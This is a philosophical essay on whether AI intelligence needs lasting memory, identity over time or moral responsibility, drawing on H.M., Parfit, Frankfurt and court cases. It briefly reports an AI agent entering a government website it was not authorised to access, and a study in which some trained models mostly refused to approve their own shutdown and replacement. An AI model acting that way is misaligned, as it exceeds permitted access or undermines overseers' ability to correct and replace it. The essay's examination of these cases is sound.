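In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes a more careful case for lasting memory. He thinks general intelligence is like a biological species. Members of a species share many features because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those features together, but individuals vary and the boundary is fuzzy. Similarly, he argues, intelligence is a cluster of abilities plus whatever keeps them together under stress. A system that cannot retain anything new may be fast and knowledgeable, but it cannot build on experience, and Reynolds says it lacks part of what makes up intelligence.

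He proposes weighting the ten abilities by how central they are to human intelligence. Surprisingly, his illustrative weights give storage only 7%, half as much as reasoning. The system with nine perfect scores would then get 93, three points more than under equal weights. Reynolds relies on a separate index to penalise amnesia. It is the cube root of three numbers multiplied together, each between 0 and 1:

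- how well the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives changes in the test conditions;
- how much newly taught material it retains;
- how reliably it corrects its errors over several attempts.

To measure retention, a tester teaches the system something and tests it again in new sessions after one, three and seven days. If it scores 0.8 at first and then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, it has retained 75%, 50% and 50%, or 58% on average. A system that scores 0.2 for retention and 0.9 for each of the other two numbers in Reynolds's index gets 0.54 overall. If it retains nothing, its overall score is zero, as it would be with a geometric mean.

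The comparison with species undermines this harsh judgement. A cat that loses a leg is still a cat, because membership of a cluster does not depend on any one feature. By the same reasoning, an intelligent person who loses the ability to store new facts is still intelligent. Reynolds accepts that membership comes in degrees, so he can call H.M. a less typical case of general intelligence, but the cluster theory gives him no reason to treat one missing ability as decisive.

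He also makes a testable prediction. If two models reason equally well today but one retains much less of what it learns, he expects that one to do worse on new reasoning problems in a fresh session three days later. He says that his account of how reasoning depends on memory is wrong if this does not happen. It is hard to see why it would happen to a model with fixed weights. The model runs the same function in every fresh session, so it should do just as well three days later on problems of equal difficulty. H.M.'s IQ also held up for more than forty years after his operation.

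### What H.M. lacked

H.M. nevertheless could not live independently, so his memory loss affected more than his score on a memory test. Most definitions of intelligence include learning, and he had lost most of his ability to learn new facts. In that sense he had lost part of his intelligence, although his reasoning was as good as before. His IQ did not reflect this loss because an IQ test takes only a few hours and does not measure what the person remembers a week later.

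H.M. could not live alone because he lacked a record of the past. Suppose his mother had walked beside him and told him only things he had already seen or heard, such as the new address, where the mower was and that he had eaten lunch. He could have worked out the rest himself, including which way to turn and whether to eat again. A man who could not reason would have needed her to draw those conclusions for him too. Memory continuity was therefore an instrumental requirement for H.M. to live alone.

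The same goes for more intellectual work. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a doctoral student who developed amnesia after brain inflammation. His verbal IQ was 116 and his language and executive functions were normal, but he had to give up his doctorate because he could not remember enough.

H.M.'s mother would also have been choosing which fact he needed at each moment. A helper who recited everything since 1953 would have been useless. Some of the intelligence in the arrangement would therefore have been hers, and a filing system that replaced her would need to make the same choices.

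H.M. and a language model with fixed weights both have a large store of knowledge from before a certain date, can reason about what is in front of them, and keep no new facts after that date. If H.M. was intelligent despite his amnesia, then amnesia alone is not a reason to deny that a model is intelligent. His case does not show that the model is intelligent, since critics dispute whether a model reasons at all.

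H.M. improved at mirror tracing over three days, whereas nothing a model does in one conversation makes it more skilful in the next. But a model can refer back to a long document throughout a conversation, while H.M. lost a number as soon as someone distracted him. As with the levers, the length of the episode matters. An amnesic person's episodes last minutes, and a model's can include days of work.

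### Notebooks

If H.M. mainly needed a record, a written one might have been enough. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up.

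Clark and Chalmers do not think every written record counts as part of somebody's memory. In their example, Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the address down because he accepted it at the time. A model's saved notes can meet these conditions fairly well if the software always supplies them and the model wrote them itself, but not if the user can switch the notes off or the software often fails to find the right one.

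Hendrycks and colleagues call such aids "contortions" that hide a weakness. Giving the model a long stretch of text to process takes a lot of computation and, they argue, won't be enough for tasks that last days or weeks. Searching a database can supply facts, but they don't think it replaces a memory that grows with experience.

Reynolds is more tolerant. He distinguishes aids that extend an ability from aids that stand in for one, and proposes to tell them apart by damaging or removing them. Suppose a system recalls 80% of what a tester asks about when its database is intact, 70% when part of the database is corrupted, and 65% when it is removed. The database then extends an ability the system already has. If the figures are 80%, 45% and 20%, the system depends on the database for most of its recall.

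Testing a system without its database is useful before relying on it, since databases do fail. But the test does not settle what the system can do when nothing is broken. A very short-sighted surgeon cannot operate without her glasses, but that does not make her a bad surgeon. Similarly, H.M.'s memory collapsed when Scoville removed much of his hippocampus, but that does not show that he had no real memory before. Reynolds could reply that the hippocampus was part of H.M., whereas a database is not part of a model. The argument then depends on what counts as part of the system, which removing the database does not establish. Stored notes can count only if we are judging the whole product rather than the model alone.

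Notes have more serious limits than being outside the model. Somebody who writes two pages a day and reads a page a minute will need more than twelve hours to reread a year's notes. She needs an index, and she has to realise that there is something to look up. If a colleague mentions a trip to Leeds, a person with a normal memory may recall that the Leeds office is closed that week. Someone who relies on notes finds this out only if she thinks to check, or if the index's designer foresaw the connection.

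Written notes are also better for facts than for skills. A page of advice can improve a tennis player's serve a little, but not as much as a month of practice. H.M., by contrast, could learn a skill but not remember practising it. The difference is smaller for a language model, because much of its work is in words and a good written procedure can change how it performs. Notes therefore give it some of what people get from practice, though it has to read them again every time.

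Memory aids have already helped models a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, achieved its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with software that managed what stayed in its text. One of the 2026 achievements that Genewein and colleagues list is the conversion of Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that long texts could handle tasks of that length. But this task was unusually suitable, because the converted code was a record of what the system had done and tests could show what still didn't work. Looking after a patient or running a school for two weeks leaves a much patchier record.

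### Learning that changes the model

The alternative to notes is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after its release. The main difficulty is that new learning can damage old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, imagine a program that estimates café bills by adding a price for each item. After a £10 bill for one coffee and one cake, it prices each at £5. It then learns that coffee alone costs £3 and corrects that price, but it leaves cake at £5. As a result, it now estimates coffee and cake together at £8, a bill it used to get right.

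Prices of £3 and £7 would fit both bills, and the program would find them if it kept training on the old bill while it learned the new one. But each of a language model's weights contributes to a vast number of answers, and its developer cannot repeat all its training whenever a user mentions a new address. Developers can instead mix a sample of old material with the new, restrict which weights may change, or add a small separate set of weights for new learning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest these added weights as a possible form of long-term memory.

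The hippocampus may be the brain's solution to the same problem. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus records new events quickly, then replays them so that the rest of the brain can absorb them gradually without losing what it has already learned. This would explain why H.M. lost some memories from the three years before his operation but kept those from his childhood, since the older memories no longer depended on the part that Scoville removed.

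In late 2026, the chatbots that most people use still remember their users mainly through saved text. Their developers update them by training and releasing new versions, which differs from learning on the job. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, would remove one of the clearest differences between these models and people. A model that got better at a job by doing it would probably be more useful than one that relied on saved notes, and it would be more intelligent by definitions that include learning.

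Changing a model's weights after each conversation would also create a privacy problem that notes mostly avoid. Millions of people use the same weights, so one user's private affairs might turn up in another user's answers. A developer could prevent this by giving each user a separate set of added weights, but then a lawyer's copy and a nurse's copy that were identical on Monday would have learned different things by Friday.

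## Being the same individual over time

Whether the lawyer's copy and the nurse's copy are one individual or two is a different question from what each remembers. Memory is a capacity that something has or lacks at a given moment, while identity is a relation between a thing at one time and a thing at another. H.M. lost most of his ability to form memories but stayed the same man. A perfect duplicate of a woman, made this morning, would seem to remember her wedding even though the duplicate had never married.

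### Locke, Reid and Parfit

The English philosopher John Locke based identity on memory, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing in different times and places. In his view, a person extends back as far as she is conscious of her past thoughts and actions. If a prince's memories moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince, even though the neighbours would take him for the cobbler. Locke called "person" a "forensic term", meaning one used for questions of law and merit. Intelligence is only part of his definition, so a being could be intelligent without being a person.

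Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, objected in 1785 with the story of a brave officer. As a boy he was flogged for robbing an orchard, as a young officer he captured an enemy flag, and late in life he became a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. The same problem can arise in long chatbot conversations. When the text grows too long for the model to take in, the software may drop the oldest messages. The latest reply then draws on later messages that were themselves based on the dropped ones.

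Derek Parfit dealt with Reid's case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or carrying out an intention. It is strong if at least half as many connections hold as ordinarily hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Suppose a woman loses a tenth of her connections each year. She is strongly connected to herself six years ago (0.9⁶ is 53%) but not seven years ago (0.9⁷ is 48%). She is still continuous with herself at twenty, because she is strongly connected from each year to the next. The general is continuous with the boy in the same way.

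Parfit then imagined that surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet he is as closely connected to each as he would be to himself after a night's sleep. Parfit concluded that connectedness and continuity matter in survival, rather than identity. He thought they could have any cause, even a machine that destroyed a traveller on Earth and built a replica on Mars. Other philosophers hold that a person is a living organism, which would not survive that journey.

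### What the individual could be

A person's body, memories and character normally stay together, so nobody has to choose between them to identify the person, but a chatbot's equivalents often separate. If a woman plans her father's birthday with a chatbot that plays Bella, a cheerful event organiser, "Bella" could refer to the model's weights, one copy of the model running on particular machines, the conversation, or the persona.

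| What Bella is | The next message goes to another data centre | The user copies the conversation and continues both copies | Another company's model takes over the conversation | The user tells the chatbot to be a gruff accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same | One individual in both | Different | Same |
| One running copy | Different | Two, if different machines run them | Different | Same |
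| The conversation | Same | Two, with equal claims to be the original | Same | Same |
| The persona | Same | One character in two places | Same, if the new model plays her well | Different |

The second event is like Parfit's divided-brain case, except that it takes a few seconds and requires no surgery. If Bella is the model's weights, she is the same individual that millions of strangers are talking to.

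### Whether anyone lasts through a conversation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks users are wrong to feel that one companion is present throughout a conversation with a chatbot. In *AI consciousness: A centrist manifesto* (2025), he points out that a data centre in Vancouver may compute one reply, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the one after that. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, where even detailed notes don't make the new doctor the same person as the last.

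In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two doctors differ in much more than their notes. Two running copies of one model have the same dispositions, so the fair comparison is with a second doctor who duplicates the first, including their memories. Keeling and Street also say the character exists in the exchange between user and software, so it could continue even if several models took turns. This part of their case assumes, without trying to prove it, that something has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to predict what it does.

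Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the chatbot with the conversation. He calls it a thread, a series of running copies in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that he reaches this view by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects the weights because they compute nothing by themselves, and the machine because it serves many conversations, any of which may move to another machine. He rejects the model because it can change partway through a conversation without the user's partner seeming to vanish. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts although no single computer holds it.

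Congdon doubts that threads are a natural unit. Software could switch models after every fragment of text, and he expects the answer would still be coherent. A user could also tell the chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread would continue, but with little of the character left.

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) doubts that a simple chatbot has "a self worth preserving", since it has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. He describes the model as playing a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and notes that the user can always rewind and follow a different branch. He allows that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might make talk of a self more appropriate. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what consciousness could be like for such a system, and expects any answer to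 involve fragmented time and a "radically fractured form of selfhood".

Birch is right that no physical thing lasts through the conversation as a body would. But he goes too far in saying that no plausible theory of personal identity supports the user's impression of talking to the same individual throughout. Parfit's theory could support it, because it allows psychological continuity to have any cause. That would require a model to have psychological states to connect, and whether it does is a separate dispute.

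What a model says about its own identity is poor evidence, because a little training changes it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Depending on the version, "I" meant the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. They then described an identical system running elsewhere and asked each model whether it was "you". Models without this training said yes less than 1% of the time. Versions trained to use "I" for the weights said yes 70% of the time, and those trained to use it for the running process never did. The training changed how the models described themselves, but it can hardly have changed what sort of thing they were.

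### Whether solving a problem takes one individual

The birthday plan is equally good whichever of these views is right. Shanahan points out that software can suspend a model between two fragments of text for any length of time without affecting what it writes. If the model stops halfway through a proof, the second half will be just as sound after a year's pause or a move to an equivalent machine. Birch and Chalmers could disagree about whether one individual wrote both halves and still agree on how good the proof is.

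Reasoning needs its earlier steps to remain available, but one individual need not have taken them all. A case William James described in 1890 seems to count against this. Twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks hard about his own word. Nobody thinks the whole sentence. Similarly, if one individual considers the premises and another draws the conclusion, it may seem that nobody has reasoned from one to the other. But James's men don't talk to each other. If each man told the next his own word and all the words he had heard, the twelfth would have the complete sentence. Kant had imagined something similar a century earlier, a row of substances in which each passes its states to the next, as one billiard ball passes motion to another. The last would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own without having been the same person throughout.

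Groups of people are a more realistic case. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements together. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second, much as a general factor does in individual IQ tests. This group factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence.

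Other researchers disputed both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and argued that the evidence for one general factor was weak. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups. They found the general factor again, and reported that the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

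*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two medical trials in which the way doctors and the model worked together mattered a great deal. In the first, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial, doctor and model assessed the case separately before the model combined their views, and the doctors then scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

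Several individuals can solve a problem together, even if Bates and Gupta are right about where a group's ability comes from. But every member of Woolley's groups was a person with a past, so her experiments cannot show that problems could be solved without any lasting individuals.

If the intelligence belonged to the persona, Bella, replacing her with another persona should change how well the system answers. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, assigned 162 roles to language models from four families and asked them 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not generally improve accuracy. Some role did help on many questions, but the researchers could not reliably predict which one.

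Those models are old, and later results are more mixed. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Pedro Henrique Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the persona sometimes lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Savir Basil and colleagues gave six models graduate-level questions. Expert roles rarely helped, while roles such as a toddler often lowered scores. A model playing a toddler may answer wrongly because the role calls for it, even if it still has the knowledge. These experiments suggest that a persona can hide or disturb an ability but adds little to it. They don't test persistence directly, because the persona never changed during a question. A better test would change the persona halfway through a long problem and keep the work done so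 far.

### Work that passes from hand to hand

A defender of lasting identity might accept all this for a proof or a birthday party but object that serious intellectual work takes years. Someone has to turn down other projects, put up with boredom and keep promises to colleagues. *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, gives this idea a philosophical basis. Korsgaard argues that almost any action takes time, so a person who starts one relies on her later self to finish it. To act at all, she has to regard herself as one agent over time, whatever the metaphysical facts about identity are.

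Korsgaard is surely right that a plan is useless if whoever works on it tomorrow ignores it, but that person can be someone other than the planner. James Murray became editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in 1879 and died in 1915, and his colleagues completed it in 1928 using millions of paper slips and an agreed way of writing entries. Being the same individual doesn't guarantee commitment either, since many people start novels and never finish them.

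Software provides an example with much shorter shifts. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude, working in parallel over nearly 2,000 sessions, had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. New sessions began without the memory of earlier ones and relied on the code, progress notes and test results. The compiler came to about 100,000 lines and could build the core of the Linux operating system, though it still relied on an existing compiler for one step. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Better notes or a more capable model might have prevented some of that, but it is hard to see how merely being one individual would have. The commitment to the project was largely Carlini's, since he had supplied the goal and most of the tests.

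Intelligence doesn't require being the same individual over time. Suppose an engineer has spent five years on a bridge. If a perfect duplicate with all her knowledge and intentions replaced her overnight, the bridge would be no worse. If she stayed but lost her notes, her memory of the project and her interest in it, the work would stop, even though she would be the same person. The project depends on stable goals, good records and somebody able to use them. Identity is useful to humans because it usually brings these together, as we remember our own plans better than other people's and care more about finishing them.

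Attachment to being one particular individual could even get in the way when work has to pass from one worker to another. Hao and Ho asked their models to approve a plan to shut them down and let an identical system take over the work. The versions trained to identify with their goal agreed 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models and 11% for those trained to identify with one running process. The scenarios were invented and each version had only one training run, so the results may not predict what such models would do at work. Identity does matter for promises. Murray's successors could finish his dictionary without having made his promises, but a colleague who wants to hold someone to a promise has to know who made it.

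## What moral responsibility requires that intelligence does not

Blame is directed at a particular person. Suppose Nadia, a clerk at a health clinic, opens her neighbour's medical file because she is curious why he has been off work. Her job gives her no reason to look. When the neighbour finds out, he blames her, and most people would agree with him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but she may not deserve blame for it. Young children also cause harm without being morally responsible for it.

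### Four conditions

Philosophers disagree about the details, but they usually discuss four conditions a person must meet before blame is fair. Each condition has a matching excuse and depends on one of the disputed properties.

| Condition | What would excuse Nadia | Property it calls on |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A software fault opened the file while she was typing something else | Agency |
| Knowledge | She mistyped a number and thought the file belonged to the patient at her desk | Self-model |
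| Responding to moral reasons | A delusion stops her from seeing that anyone else's privacy matters | Self-government |
| Being the one who did it | A colleague had used her password | Persistent identity |

Initiation isn't in the table, because being asked to do something doesn't excuse doing it. If Nadia's sister had asked her to look and she had agreed, she would be just as much to blame.

The knowledge that moral responsibility requires is mostly about the world, such as whose file it is, but a person also has to know what she herself is doing. It would have been unfair to blame John Perry for the trail of sugar in the supermarket before he realised that he was the one leaving it. Philosophers disagree about how much Nadia has to know, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out several possibilities. She may have to be aware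 that looking is wrong, all things considered. It may instead be enough that she believes the file is private, which is what makes looking wrong, or merely that she could have become aware of this.

Philosophers have argued longest about control. Many people assume that Nadia controls what she does only if she could have done otherwise. If so, a machine whose output follows inevitably from its program and input can never be to blame, and perhaps people can't be either, if physics fixes what they do. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this assumption with a story that fits Nadia's case. In Nadia's version, a colleague wants the file open and has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her open it if she shows any sign of hesitating. She doesn't hesitate, so the device stays idle. She could not have avoided opening the file, yet she did it for her own reasons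 and seems as blameworthy as she would be without the device.

Critics asked how the device could detect in time what Nadia will do. If some earlier sign guarantees her act, the act was already inevitable, and people who think inevitability rules out blame will not agree that she deserves it. If the sign guarantees nothing, she might still have held back at the last moment. Frankfurt later explained that his main point was narrower, that making an act unavoidable is different from bringing it about. That seems right, and it means that "it could only do what its program made it do" is a weaker excuse for a machine than it sounds, and that a machine that isn't responsible must lack something other than the ability to act differently.

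### Three accounts of one act

Frankfurt's own suggestion, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), concerns a person's attitude to her desires. Nadia wants to read the file, and she may also have a view about that desire. If she is happy to be someone who acts on her curiosity, the act is fully hers. If she wishes that curiosity didn't move her, and it overpowers her anyway, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug against his own will. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a creature with no view about which of its desires should move it to act. Small children and most animals are probably wantons. The account therefore requires self-government. It also requires a self-model, since nobody can have a view about her own desires without information about them.

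In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at the process that led to the act. They keep that process the same and ask what Nadia would have done if her reasons had been different. Perhaps she would have stopped if the clinic dismissed people for opening files, or if the neighbour had once told her that he dreaded anyone learning about his illness. To be responsible, she must recognise a sensible pattern of reasons, some of them moral, and at least one such reason must be able to stop her. The process must also be her own, and it becomes hers when she comes to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for other people's anger and thanks. This last condition requires something close to a sense of self, which intelligence does not seem to need.

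In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson started from the position of the person wronged, here the neighbour. He thought that praise and blame grow out of emotions such as gratitude and resentment, which respond to the goodwill, indifference or contempt that people show each other. The neighbour resents Nadia because she cared more about her curiosity than about him. If he learns that she mistyped a number, he no longer has reason to resent her, since the mistake shows no lack of regard. If he learns that she had a severe delusion, he may stop seeing her as someone to resent at all, and think instead about how to treat her illness or keep her away from the files.

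The ordinary Nadia is blameworthy on all three accounts. The accounts differ if she despises her own nosiness and gives in to it regularly. On Frankfurt's account, she may not be blameworthy, because she has disowned the desire that moved her. Fischer and Ravizza would point out that she always stops when her supervisor walks past, so she can respond to reasons. Strawson's neighbour might soften when he sees how ashamed she is, but he still has something to resent. Fischer and Ravizza's view seems more plausible here, since plenty of wrongdoers dislike what they are doing. One objection to their standard is that a person might still count as responsible even if her compulsion were so strong that only a fire alarm would interrupt it.

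None of these accounts requires Nadia to be clever. A gifted nine-year-old who is much better at algebra than she is would deserve less blame for opening the same file. He already has agency, and he is the same boy from one week to the next, but he is less able to see why privacy matters to other people and to hold himself back because of it. His case is good evidence that moral responsibility requires something intelligence does not.

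### Forgetting the crime

A court has had to consider whether responsibility also requires memory. Locke, who called "person" a forensic term, accepted that judges punish a man for what he did while drunk even if he can't remember it, but only because they can't tell real forgetting from pretence. He thought that on Judgement Day nobody would have to answer for something he knew nothing of.

In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Vernon Madison, who had been sentenced to death in Alabama for killing a police officer in 1985. Decades later, he had several strokes, was diagnosed with dementia and said he could no longer remember the crime. The Court held that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, may permit a state to execute a prisoner who cannot remember his crime. The test is whether he can rationally understand why the state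 wants to execute him. The Court also held that the amendment may prohibit executing someone whose dementia removes that understanding, just as it may for someone with psychotic delusions. It did not decide whether Madison had that understanding. It set aside the Alabama court's ruling that he could be executed, because it was unsure whether that court had got the law right, and sent the case back.

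Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, considered a prisoner who has really forgotten, so Locke's worry about pretence doesn't arise. She argued that people can understand many things they don't remember. Hardly anyone remembers their first day at school, but a woman whose mother tells her she was sent home that day for hitting a classmate can easily understand the story. Kagan added that memory loss can still matter when combined with other problems. A prisoner who quickly forgets whatever he learns might also forget the explanation of his punishment. H.M., who forgot a number as soon as his attention moved, might have been in that position.

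The ruling is about whether a state may carry out a sentence, and nobody in the case argued that Madison's strokes had made him innocent. It also interprets a constitution, which is different from working out who deserves blame. Even so, it fits what most people think about simpler cases. A driver who hits a cyclist and loses all memory of the crash through concussion still did it, and the police can prove it from other people's evidence. Memory matters less than Locke thought, and mostly affects whether the culprit can acknowledge the act as his own and make sense of how others respond.

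### Intellectual disability and blame

An earlier Supreme Court case is evidence that responsibility has something to do with intelligence, though the boy who is good at algebra might suggest otherwise. In 1996 Daryl Atkins and another man abducted, robbed and killed a man in Virginia, and a jury sentenced Atkins to death. A psychologist for the defence measured his IQ at 59. A psychologist for the prosecution, who did not give him an intelligence test, thought he was of at least average intelligence.

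In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Court said that they often know right from wrong and should be tried and punished if they meet the law's requirements for criminal responsibility, but that their disabilities "diminish their personal culpability". It reasoned that if even the average murderer isn't culpable enough for the death penalty, someone less culpable certainly isn't.

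The abilities the Court had in mind include processing information, learning from experience, reasoning logically, controlling impulses and understanding other people's reactions. Gottfredson's definition of intelligence contains at least two of these, reasoning and learning from experience. So intelligence matters for blame, along with goals, self-control and a self. A person needs a fair amount of intelligence to foresee how an act will affect somebody else and to weigh that against what she wants.

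Intelligence seems to matter to blame up to a point, after which blame depends mostly on other things. Nobody thinks that Nadia would become a third more blameworthy if her IQ went from 100 to 133. Nor would a low test score alone meet the clinical definitions on which the Court relied, which also require serious limits in everyday skills such as looking after oneself.

The Court also reasoned that people with intellectual disabilities run a greater risk of wrongful execution, a concern that has little to do with blame. They may confess to things they didn't do, give their lawyers less help, and seem to lack remorse in court when they feel it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, would have left the question to judges and juries assessing the particular offender. His objection was mainly about who should decide. It doesn't challenge the link between understanding and blame, since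 a jury assessing the individual would consider much the same abilities.

A morally responsible agent has to be intelligent enough to understand what she is doing and why it matters. But a system can be intelligent without being an appropriate target for blame. An oracle that predicted epidemics perfectly would be one such system.

### Keshet on commitments

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that current AI systems cannot be morally responsible. He holds that only an agent with commitments of its own can be to blame, which is why nobody blames a person for harm done during an epileptic seizure. To have a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to treat its actions as its own. On his account, a person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" when there is no dog has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that reads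 22°C in a colder room has merely malfunctioned, because its reading has a meaning only for the people who use it.

Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, because they work from statistical patterns in text and not from reasons. He is right that the random element in a model's output can make it answer differently on different days without turning its answers into choices. A clerk who tossed a coin to decide whether to open each file would be no freer than Nadia.

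A follower of Fischer and Ravizza has a good answer to the rest. People's thoughts can also be described without mentioning reasons, in terms of cells and electrical signals, but few people conclude from this that humans never act for reasons. Whether someone responds to reasons depends on how their behaviour changes when the reasons change. A model might refuse to open a medical file for a user who is merely curious, but open it for a doctor who urgently needs an unconscious patient's blood group. It would then seem to be responding to reasons, at least in a small way.

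Keshet considers this objection and replies that the agent must also recognise reasons as reasons and regard its actions as its own, which he says models do not do. He points out that a model may write in one place that people ought to keep promises and in another defend breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. This inconsistency is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people are inconsistent too and later models might be less so. His point about ownership is harder to answer, because a commitment has to bind somebody later on. If a model promises a user never to mention her illness, saved notes could carry the promise into the next conversation, but the model would read it there as text about what an earlier run said. It remains disputed whether the model could treat that promise as its own.

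The two parts of his argument have different implications for intelligence. If models grasp no meaning at all, we would have reason to doubt both their intelligence and their responsibility. But if they only lack commitments, their answers could be as intelligent as anyone's.

### Levels of agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, arrive at a similar verdict on present systems but leave more room for future ones. They distinguish three kinds of agency:

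- Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the surroundings. A bacterium has it.
- Autonomous agency also requires setting one's own goals, having worthwhile options to choose from, and being able to examine and change one's values. The values must not simply result from manipulation or oppression.
- Moral agency requires that moral duties can guide what the agent does and that others can fairly hold it responsible.

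A bear that takes food from a campsite has basic agency and is probably conscious, but nobody thinks it is guilty of theft. Being morally responsible is also different from being owed moral concern. It would be wrong to torture the bear for fun, even though it isn't morally responsible for what it does.

Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI has even basic agency, because it works within rigid limits that its designers set. They compare today's systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values imposed from outside and no ability to revise them. The claim about rigid limits fits poorly with an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that nobody had authorised it to enter. Formosa and colleagues could answer that straying from instructions is not the same as revising one's values, and that the agent was still looking for answers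 in a test that other people had set. This is a good defence of their view about autonomous agency, but a weaker one of their view about basic agency, since finding an unforeseen route to a goal is a large part of what people mean by agency.

Formosa and colleagues do think that a machine without consciousness might one day have a limited form of moral agency. They begin with a toaster whose warning light makes it safer, though the toaster has no sense that it ought to warn anyone. By contrast, a system that could identify what matters morally in many unfamiliar situations, weigh conflicting principles and act on the result might count as a moral agent of a sort. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that moral deliberation needs consciousness, which would rule this out. Formosa and colleagues reply only that the possibility is worth exploring, and they admit that such a system might be matching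 patterns instead of deliberating. But Himma still has to explain what consciousness adds to a decision that already takes account of every relevant reason. The most likely answer is guilt, or caring about the person one has harmed, and these matter much more to Strawson's account of blame than to Fischer and Ravizza's.

### Accountable but not to blame

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a moral agent does not need a mind. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it operates. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) contrasts this "mind-less morality" with the view that behaviour without mental states can never have a moral quality,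 however human it looks.

The idea is more plausible because Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog that saves people's lives is the source of something good, but it is playing a game and deserves no moral credit. Similarly, a program could be the source of a harm, and so accountable for it, without being morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders suggest repairing, disconnecting or deleting such a program.

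*Beyond Personhood (2024)* objects that even if we judge agents only by what they do, a moral agent has to be something that others can hold responsible, and AI systems are not. Floridi and Sanders would say that this assumes the link between moral agency and responsibility that they reject, and that it is useful to know which program did the damage whether or not it deserves blame. But engineers also find the cracked girder after a bridge collapses, and they replace it without calling it a moral agent. A program that learns is more like a dog than a girder, so there is some reason to call it an agent, but calling it a moral agent adds little beyond the fact that people got hurt.

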